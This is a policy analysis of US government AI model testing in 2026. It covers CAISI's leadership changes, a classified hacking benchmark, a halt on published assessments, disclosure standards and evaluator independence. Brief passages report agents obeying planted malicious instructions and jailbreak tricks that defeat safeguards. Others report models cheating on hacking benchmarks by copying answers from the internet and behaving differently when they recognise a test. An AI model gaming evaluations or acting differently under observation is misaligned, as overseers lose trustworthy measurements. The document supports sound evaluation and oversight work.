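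So far the mission has not stopped staff from working on the newest dangers. In October 2026 the centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance for companies whose AI agents take serious actions that nobody told them to take. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including monitoring agents for unexpected activity, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

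The administration's choice of leaders is harder to defend as a way of setting the centre's agenda. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had been director for four days in April 2026 when the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the request stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times reprinted. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic.

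A tester's former employer can be a legitimate concern, since the centre assesses models from Anthropic and its rivals. Agencies usually address this by keeping the official out of decisions about that company. A general rule would also cover former employees of other developers, yet Christiano, who came from OpenAI, remained as head of AI safety. His post is more junior than Burns's, so the comparison doesn't prove that the White House singled out Anthropic, but it makes it less likely that the White House was applying a neutral rule.

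Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over later that month and resigned in July. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the confirmation of his resignation to Monday 20 July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, the centre's third head since April, and was still doing both jobs in November. Reports of Fall's departure give no reason for it, so it is not evidence of political pressure. But it means the person who should argue for the centre's staff also has to run the rest of NIST.

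### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, as the administration was reacting to models such as Mythos that can carry out cyberattacks. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a testing process. The NSA is a military intelligence agency that also protects secret government systems, and CISA defends civilian networks. The three had to consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, and the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director.

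The process works in five steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can hack, and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
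4. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The Commerce Department has a say in designing the process but is not among the officials whom the NSA director must consult about a particular model. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed order with a draft that Trump rejected in May. The draft gave the department a smaller role, leaving the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations. It also allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

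The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark. Hickok (2026) opposes the order but offers a reason in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*: adversaries who knew the tests could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Secrecy also stops developers from training a model on the test questions, which would raise its score without showing how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

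These reasons for secrecy apply better to the test questions than to the threshold or the results. Suppose the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, the threshold is 60, and a model solves 55. The score is a finding, and testers should report it regardless of what result anyone wanted. The threshold is a policy choice, because it depends on how many harmless models the government is willing to review to avoid missing a dangerous one. If both numbers were public, an outsider could accept the score and argue that the threshold should be 50. When both are secret, she learns at most that the model isn't covered, and she can't tell whether the model is weak or the threshold lenient, or whether somebody moved the threshold after seeing the score.

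Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office. Both can still investigate under other laws, but they would need people with security clearances and would have to know that a questionable decision had been made. Outside researchers could learn the results only if the agencies chose to share them, which the order allows "as appropriate".

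The order does not require developers to take part, and it rules out any compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers stay away, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also points out that the order provides no new funding and leaves unclear which organisation should do the technical work of building the benchmark.

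The centre already did some of that work. Some administration officials complained that the order assigned a new group to do what the centre was doing, according to the Hindustan Times. A national security memorandum later the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats, but not the centre.

The White House met its August deadline for the framework, according to an Axios report cited in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, but did not publish the contents. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The National Cyber Director's office then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.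 Keeping the framework's general rules secret is harder to justify than keeping the test questions secret, because a rule about how a company volunteers for testing would not help anyone break into a computer.

### The halt on public reports

The centre lost control over some of its announcements before anyone stopped its reports. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Unnamed sources told the Hindustan Times that White House officials ordered the removal while finishing Executive Order 14409. Most of the information remained public, because Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes that company's agreement and the trade press had reported the others. The deletion concerned the centre's partnerships and did not affect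 any research findings.

In June, days after Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect, the same unnamed sources said. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston praised Cairncross and called the President's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort", but did not confirm or deny the instruction. By this account, the centre kept testing models internally and withheld the results for administrative reasons. None of the officials in the report claimed that the assessments were wrong.

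The halt was not complete, so the Associated Press statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. On 17 July the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The centre's staff finished that assessment on 8 July, well after the instruction (CAISI, 2026). On 23 July the centre published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), a study of another Chinese model done jointly with the British institute, and updated it in August. The October guidance followed.

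Both July reports concern Chinese models. In late 2024 the centre published tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but it appears not to have published a comparable report on an American model since the June instruction. No public source explains why the assessments of Chinese models went ahead.

There is a reasonable argument for treating the two groups differently. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it, and the American government can't have it repaired or withdrawn. It can only warn people. An American company that keeps its model on its own servers can fix a weakness once the centre reports it privately, and publishing before the fix would help attackers. This argument supports a delay of weeks or months while the company repairs its model, but not withholding the findings indefinitely.

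The reported reason for the halt also suggested that it would end once agencies had implemented the order. The main deadline for the testing framework was 1 August, and the White House reportedly met it, but in November the Associated Press still described the publishing of research as stopped.

A buyer who reads only the released reports learns that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing cyberattacks and that Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting them, but finds only scattered comparisons for American models. The Kimi K3 report, for example, describes a simulated attack on a company network in which the most capable American models reached step 28.5 of 32 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the figures show how far those models could go but not how well the companies' protections work, which the unreleased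 assessments might have shown.

According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The best-documented questions from that month, however, are about the administration's restrictions on access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, raised them in a letter to the administration on 3 August. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and argued that a "black-box" process could push foreign customers towards Chinese models. In October, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026) pressed Lutnick and the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, to respond to earlier inquiries, though it is unclear whether any of these concerned the centre.

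### Whether the 2025 order required publication

Executive Order 14303, the 2025 order on research standards, seems to forbid the halt if read literally, because it requires agencies to release the conclusions of influential research. An assessment of a widely used American model would probably count as influential, because companies would consult it before buying and officials could use it when deciding on export controls.

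The duty has exceptions for business secrets and national security. If a developer has shown the centre confidential details of its model, staff could leave those out and release the rest. The national security exception is much harder to work around, because the order does not cover such work except as far as the agency head chooses to apply it. The centre's web page describes its evaluations as tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, so Lutnick could keep nearly all of them outside the order without announcing a decision.

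But the clause gives this discretion to Lutnick, and the press reports attribute the instruction to White House officials. If he agreed with it, he is the person to ask for reasons, but if he only passed it on, he did not make a decision for which the order holds him responsible. The difference matters to a legislator who wants an explanation, but it has no legal effect because nobody can sue to enforce the order.

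The two assessments of Chinese models also weaken any claim that the centre's work is too sensitive to publish. They contain the same kind of information as the unreleased reports would, including how well a model can write attacks and whether its safeguards hold. A neutral exemption would depend on how dangerous particular details are, whichever country the model came from. The 2025 order could at most embarrass the administration for breaking the spirit of its own rules.

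### The new name and the line to the White House

The centre's latest name follows an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The 2025 name change dropped the word "safety" and came with a new mission. The 2026 change seems to have affected the centre's work very little, since the task list on its website is close to the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

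A larger change may have come with the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026 to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists three others who will help lead it: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, the personnel director who carried out the transfer of career staff to Schedule Policy/Career. None of them comes from the Commerce Department. The force reports to Trump and Wiles, and its duties include the government's engagement with AI companies. On its website, the centre still describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing.

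In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre "recently were asked to informally report to an office of the White House". Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the discussions and wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. The article does not name the office, which could be the Super Intelligence Force, the National Cyber Director's office or another. The headline says staff already report to the White House, but the text says only that they were asked to. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

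If the account is accurate, the President has gained little formal power, because he could already direct the centre through Lutnick. But Lutnick testifies to Congress, and anyone can request his department's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act does not cover the President's closest advisers, so an instruction from one of them would be harder to trace. Staff would also have two sets of superiors. If the White House office wanted them to drop a test and NIST's director wanted it finished, they would have no clear rule about whom to obey, and a researcher who objected would not know whose decision to challenge.

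### The case for closer control and the case against it

The administration's public defence is that it is coordinating the work of different agencies. Huston said that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. Companies could reasonably want one government answer about a model instead of conflicting answers from several agencies. The October guidance shows that the centre can work with the NSA and CISA. But coordination would not in itself require the centre to stop publishing, and some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

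Cairncross and Bessent have pushed for testing to give more weight to security. An assessment would be dangerous if it explained how to defeat a model's safeguards or listed unpatched flaws that the model had found in common software. Reports can leave such details out, as the Kimi K3 study does by giving scores and describing the tests without attack instructions. A criminal could still use the scores to choose a model, but the government evidently thought that risk acceptable for Kimi K3.

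The Associated Press reports an unattributed argument that moving closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Anthropic episode supports the point about prominence, because the people who decided had access to the President and the centre did not. The point about money is weaker, because a White House office can ask for a larger appropriation or find another loan, but only Congress can appropriate the money. An adviser whom the President can exclude at any time may also have a reason to avoid bringing him bad news.

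Critics of closer control make different complaints. Hickok wrote in June, before the two Chinese reports appeared, that the government was censoring the centre's work. That now seems too strong a description of all its output, though it may fit the assessments of American models. Hickok would have preferred an order setting up a robust public standard for evaluating AI. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out policy. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that treating model safety as a security matter sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He said decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

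Toh's point holds even if every secret decision is correct. The NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability, so a model could score below its threshold and still leak personal information or treat some users unfairly. The centre's mission does not emphasise those harms either, but a civilian body that publishes its work can address them more easily than an intelligence agency.

OpenAI has also called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's testing in June. The company knows the testers well, but it is also one of the companies they test. It may think the centre's staff are the most competent judges. It may also prefer a tester that needs its cooperation to security officials who could slow its releases. The Associated Press reports a fear among critics that someone could alter or mute findings to please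 the technology industry, so distance from the White House would not be enough to make the centre independent. Sacks, by contrast, objects that an overzealous testing process could slow innovation, whichever agency runs it.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, asked what government testing is for if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. One answer is that those companies can limit what a hired evaluator sees and can end the contract. The centre's voluntary agreements share some of this weakness, since a company can also withdraw from them. The centre's main advantage over a hired evaluator is that it can speak to the public with the government's authority, and the publication halt removes that advantage.

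No public source shows that anyone has altered one of the centre's findings. Critics are concerned that this could happen, and the reported instructions cover release, announcements and lines of authority. The Kimi K3 study would have been hard to alter because British scientists put their institute's name to it. The public has no similar assurance about the unreleased assessments, because nobody outside the government can compare the drafts with the final versions.

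Congress is best placed to ask for those drafts. The centre's leadership and reporting line do not appear to have changed between the November report and early December 2026, but its congressional overseers will change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House and the Senate after winning both in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chip makers and the industry's ties to the White House. They could subpoena the centre's test results and the instructions that kept those results from the public.

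## Whether government AI evaluations can meet publication standards

If Congress obtains the US centre's unreleased assessments, its members will still have to judge whether the tests were sound. They can learn little from a result such as "3 of 10" unless they know which version of the model the staff tested, how hard the staff tried to make it succeed and what help the model had. Testers in several governments now broadly agree on what to disclose, and they already disclose much of it. The largest gap is the lack of review by outsiders before release.

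### What testers should disclose

The first seven items below draw on *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States and Britain belong to the network. The eighth is the review that American agencies must already obtain for influential findings.

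1. Which version of the model they tested, who hosted it, and whether its safeguards were on
2. The prompts, and any tools the model could use
3. How much effort and computing they spent on drawing out its abilities
4. How many times they ran each task
5. How uncertain the scores are
6. How well people do on the same tasks
7. Whether the model could have seen the answers, in training or during the test
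8. Who outside the team reviewed the work before release

A model's name does not fully identify what was tested, because companies update models without renaming them. The same model can also perform worse on one host's servers than on another's, for instance because some hosts compress models to use less computing power. The network advises testers to compare early results with published scores and investigate large differences.

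Elicitation, or drawing out a model's abilities, mostly means adjusting prompts and settings until the model attempts the task as intended. Testers who make these adjustments on the questions they later report will overstate what the model can do, just as a teacher who coached pupils on the actual exam paper would overstate what they had learned. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes and suggests dividing the questions beforehand. With 100 questions, testers might read 5 closely, adjust their prompts on 70 and report results only for the other 25.

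The choice of prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In July 2026 the US centre, then called CAISI, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, using its developer's prompt for mathematics problems. The prompt only asked for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence score. Without it, GLM-5.2's results were 5 to 10 percent lower, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The five models in the report differed by no more than 3.7 points on any of the three mathematics tests, so dropping the prompt would have put GLM-5.2 last.

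American guidance is voluntary and was still a draft when the network cited it in July. The US centre, CAISI, issued the document, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March. The draft recommends that testers report standard errors or confidence intervals, qualify their claims and take care over internet access, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented new findings on the reliability of AI agents, which matters because an agent that finishes a task once may fail on the next attempt. In August NIST (2026) announced a broader framework, TEVV-Athlon, for assessing the effects of AI systems in real use.

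### The DeepSeek report

The US centre published its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. Staff compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results:

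- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and hacking.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work.
- That DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models.
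- DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the same release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But the centre wrote in the report that including a model did not mean it was superior "on any specific task or in general", and that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" (quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*). Lutnick's first remark roughly summarises the scores. His second is policy advice, and whether a company should follow it depends on what the company wants the model for. He was entitled to give that advice, but NIST printed it in the second paragraph of a scientific release, where a reader could easily take it for one of the centre's findings.

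Some news outlets misreported the cost finding. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) accurately reported that GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar results. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* applied the figure to American models in general, and MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek's models cost 35 percent more. If GPT-5 mini does a job for $65 that costs $100 with DeepSeek, DeepSeek costs 54 percent more, and only in comparison with that one American model.

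The centre's next cost comparison, unlike the previous one, favoured DeepSeek. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Staff explained that they had excluded American models that performed much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, the unit of text that companies charge for, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The result did not suit Lutnick's message, but the centre published it, a month before the reported instruction to stop releasing assessments.

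Eric Hartford, who builds AI models without safeguards and so has a stake in the argument, called the 2025 report a political hit piece. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he objects that outsiders cannot reproduce results from private benchmarks and that the centre tested for Chinese bias but not American bias. He also objects that it conflated the risk of using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with the risk of downloading the model and running it locally, which does not.

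The private benchmarks are a real weakness, though keeping questions private also stops developers from training on them. The centre looked only for Chinese bias because the administration told it to study Chinese models in its AI Action Plan. That is a political choice of question, and NIST stated it openly. Hartford is wrong that the centre compared DeepSeek with no other open model, because it included gpt-oss, which is open. He is right that the report showed no backdoor, but NIST did not claim one in its release. "Hit piece" is also a poor description of the centre's testing in general. In July 2026 it reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried had worked on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.

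The centre has since reported a flaw that favoured an American model. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how models sometimes find answers instead of working them out. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a task with an answer from the internet, one for another OpenAI model, o3, and none for the two DeepSeek models it checked.

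This was too small to explain the gap in the DeepSeek report. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives Cybench scores of 74 percent for the American side and 40 percent for DeepSeek. Three cases in 40 tasks would account for 7.5 points if staff ran each task once, and less if they ran it several times. Even if the 74 percent includes all three, the corrected score would be about 66 percent.

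### What ten attempts can show

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested what Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do in a cyberattack. Its hardest tests take place in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In one range, "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 (UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

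If testers could run the attack thousands of times, the share of successes would settle at some rate. Ten attempts allow only a rough estimate of that rate. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples than the usual textbook formula, gives an approximate 95 percent interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The observed share, p, is 0.3, the number of attempts, n, is 10, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The formula gives (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, a range of about 11 to 60 percent.

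The difference between those two ends matters to someone defending a network. An attacker who can make five independent attempts has about a 44 percent chance of succeeding at least once at the low end and 99 percent at the high end. Narrowing the interval to about plus or minus 10 percentage points would take roughly 80 attempts. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so testing one model on one range could take 8 billion tokens.

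Three successes are enough to show that the model can finish the attack, which may be all a minister needs to know before deciding who should have access, but not how much better it is than its rivals. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 28 percent, so the two models' intervals overlap. The difference in average steps is better evidence of an improvement. But the institute's chart shows only the range from the worst run to the best, which tends to widen with more runs, and at the full budget some models had ten runs and others five.

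A month later, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The Wilson interval for that result is 31 to 83 percent. If the two versions were equally capable, nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37 percent of the time by chance. The 6 of 10 result therefore adds little evidence that the newer version is better, though it may well be, since it also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that range before.

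These intervals measure only chance variation between runs on one simulated network, "The Last Ones", which lacked the defenders and alarms of real networks. UK AISI acknowledged this and wrote that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Estimating success on other networks would require testing on more simulated networks as well as more runs. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) developed a statistical method for NIST that separates the sources of variation in benchmark scores and estimates how difficult each question is. NIST demonstrated it on 22 models and three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

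The table compares what UK AISI disclosed in its post on Mythos Preview with what the US centre disclosed in its longer report on GLM-5.2.

| Item | Mythos Preview (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Version and host | Model name only | Exact build, on the centre's own servers |
| Prompts and tools | Not in the post | Named agent software and the full mathematics prompt |
| Effort | 100 million tokens per attempt | Token or message budgets for the main agent tests |
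| Runs and uncertainty | Number of runs, with worst-to-best range | Standard errors for capability scores |
| Human comparison | Estimate of 20 hours | One science test with questions that most non-experts get wrong |
| Possible sight of answers | No discussion | A private software test alongside public ones |
| Outside reviewer | None named | None named |

Most of the gaps in the British column would take a paragraph or two to fill. The human comparison would cost money, because the institute's figure of 20 hours for a person to complete the attack is an estimate. Measuring the time with five professional hackers, each working 20 hours on the range at $150 an hour, would cost $15,000.

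### Obstacles and partial remedies

Developers do not want government reports to show rivals how their models work, but a redacted report can protect those secrets and still include the results. In the GLM-5.2 report, the US centre published scores for three American models, including Mythos Preview, and disclosed that it had tested them without some of their safeguards. On a test of writing attacks against a browser component, Mythos Preview earned 57 percent of the available points and GPT-5.5 earned 41 percent, each with a standard error of about one point. Trade secrecy is therefore a poor reason to leave such scores out of a report on an American model.

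Outside researchers can also use published scores. When sceptics argued that Mythos was overhyped because GPT-5.5 matched it on several cyber benchmarks, Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* to check. An agency could show details that must stay secret to a few outside specialists under a confidentiality agreement, then publish the specialists' names and conclusions. According to NIST, the US centre has also signed a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. ExecutiveGov reports that the two are developing ways to run evaluations when the parties cannot share the model or the test questions.

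**Details that help attackers.** Publishing test questions can help attackers and spoils the questions for testing later models. An agency can publish its method and withhold the questions, as the US centre does with its private hijacking test. The centre describes the simulated office, the malicious instructions that staff hide in emails and documents, and how staff select the attacks. Hartford's complaint still applies, because readers have to trust that the hidden questions are fair. An agency could reduce the need for trust by publishing a digital fingerprint of the question file before testing. A reviewer with clearance could then confirm that nobody had swapped the questions, and the agency could release them when it retired the test. An agency can also withhold details of unrepaired software flaws until a fixed date.

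AI evaluation results can go out of date within weeks. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At 4.7 months per doubling, capabilities would grow about sixfold during a year of journal review and about 23 percent during a six-week review.

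Reviewers can save more time by examining the method before testing begins. The network's guidance recommends preregistration, in which testers write down, review and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they get access to the model. Reviewers would then need to check only the results and any departures from the plan. Two governments can also check each other's work during the test, as UK AISI and CAISI did for Kimi K3, although neither is an outside reviewer.

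All five models in the GLM-5.2 report scored at least 95 percent on the mathematics tests, so those tests can no longer rank them, but scores on the centre's private software test ranged from 42 to 80 percent. UK AISI has the same problem with its hacking tests. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, and the institute is planning cyber ranges with active defenders. CAISI has also argued that security tests must keep changing.

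New tests make it harder to compare scores over time. When the US centre, CAISI, added questions to its test of Chinese censorship, it warned readers not to compare the new scores with those in the DeepSeek report. One remedy comes from exam boards, which compare pupils who sat different papers by estimating how hard each question was. CAISI applies this by giving each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, then calculating the probability of success from the difference. GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, which means that on a task GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

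That single number doesn't show that V4 Pro nearly matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics but trails far behind in hacking. It also depends on which tests are included. V4 Pro was about two months behind the American leaders on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, and eight months behind on the centre's. The centre committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so readers have less reason to suspect that staff picked them to get a particular answer.

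In July 2026, NIST also launched a programme that evaluates models on hidden data to keep developers from seeing the questions in advance. It begins with models that handle both images and text (PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*).

Some models behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, search the records for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation", and publish how often they occur. But the network warns that a model may recognise a test without any such remark, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to measure this. Reports should therefore treat good behaviour more cautiously than demonstrated skill, because a model that refused to attack may have done so only because it recognised the test, while one that completed a 32-step attack is able to do it either way.

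### How vague methods hide interference

Agencies can already publish the model version, host, settings, budgets, number of runs and uncertainty. With modest funding and planning, they could add human comparisons and outside review. They cannot yet let everyone rerun every test, or show that a model behaved in testing as it would in real use. CAISI has acknowledged that many AI evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured.

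An appointee could exploit that vagueness without altering any results. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 percent of attack attempts on average, and staff run three batches of ten attempts. The chance that at least one batch will have no more than one success is 38 percent, and the chance that at least one will have five or more is about the same. An appointee who wants the model to look safe, or dangerous, therefore has a fair chance of finding a batch she likes and could publish only that one. A reader who knew that staff had planned 30 attempts would notice that 20 were missing.

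She has similar freedom to choose the prompt, the comparison model and the benchmark in the headline. Using only the May 2026 cost results, a press office could truthfully announce either that DeepSeek V4 Pro was up to 53 percent cheaper than its American rival or that it was up to 41 percent more expensive. The centre published the whole range and its rule for choosing the rival, so anyone can see what either announcement would leave out.

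Weak methods also give an appointee who wants to suppress an unwelcome report a respectable reason to do so. She can object that ten attempts are too few, and she will often be right. Staff can defend a small sample much more easily if they set its size in advance in a published plan and explained what it could show.

Agencies should also record changes to a report. The GLM-5.2 assessment has 8 July on its cover but includes the developer's market value as of 17 July, so somebody edited it after the cover date. NIST's release on DeepSeek is marked "Updated November 20, 2025" with no note of what changed. Both edits may be trivial, but a dated list of changes, with the name of the person who approved each one, would let readers check.

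## Ways to give AI evaluators independence

A published test plan makes interference easier to see, but it can't stop an appointee who is willing to interfere openly. The way the government has set up the testing body determines whether she can replace the person in charge, cancel the tests or hold back the report. The table compares four arrangements that already exist or are before Congress, and a fifth that would copy the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for American legislators.

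| Design | Who appoints and removes the head | Who sets the agenda | Who can stop a report | Who pays | Who can compel access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | Ministers | Ministers | The department | Nobody |
| US centre under H.R. 9363 | Commerce Secretary | Congress in outline, then the Secretary and director | The director, and perhaps the company tested | Congress, each year | Nobody |
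| EU scientific panel | European Commission selects the experts | EU law and the Commission | Nobody can block an alert, but it need not be public | The Commission | The Commission |
| Licensed auditors under the draft Great American AI Act | The developer hires the auditor | The Act | Auditors report to the US centre, not to the public | The developer | The Act obliges developers to give access |
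| Body modelled on the CBO | Leaders of Congress | Law and committees | Nobody outside the body | Congress, each year | Congress, by subpoena |

### A unit inside a ministry

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government started it in 2023 as a £100 million taskforce and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. No Act of Parliament created it, so ministers can change its mission, budget or name without a new law.

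Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed the UK institute's name and mission in February 2025, four months before the US centre dropped "safety" from its own name. He said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. An elected government is entitled to choose which questions the institute studies. But Kyle announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day, so the department that tests the company's models was also seeking its business.

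The institute has advertised a budget of £66 million a year and, according to Transformer, has more than three times the US centre's staff. Like the centre, it tests models only by agreement with their developers. In November 2024 Kyle said the government would make the companies' testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run. No bill to do this had reached Parliament by autumn 2026.

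Even without that law, the institute has been fairly free to publish. It often reports on new models within weeks, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, and it gives away its testing software. In August 2026 it published an account of misconduct by AI agents in its own tests. The account doesn't obviously make the institute look good, so its release is decent evidence that nobody was approving only flattering reports. But the institute still chooses which results to publish and shares others privately with developers, and outsiders can't tell how the published results differ from the private ones.

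The independence of Britain's AI evaluators rests mostly on custom. The civil service code bars staff from changing a score on a minister's orders, but it gives them no right to publish the score. Outsiders can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, but departments can refuse on grounds of national security or commercial interests, and most tests of unreleased models involve one or the other. If a future technology secretary gave the instruction that the US centre reportedly received in June 2026, it would therefore probably be lawful.

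Parliament has protected other experts better. The Office for Budget Responsibility produces the government's official economic forecasts, and under a 2011 Act the chancellor can't appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a parliamentary committee. The same rule would suit the institute's director, and it would cost nothing.

### Writing the US centre into law

The main attempt to give the US centre a legal basis is the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in June with sponsors from both parties. It would keep the centre in NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The bill's main gain for independence is that a president could no longer close the centre by revoking an order.

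The bill does little to protect the director or technical experts. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director. The bill requires only that the director have suitable experience, and it sets no fixed term or limit on dismissal. It also lets the Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal hiring rules, at salaries up to the Vice President's, but does not specify how the Secretary may dismiss them.

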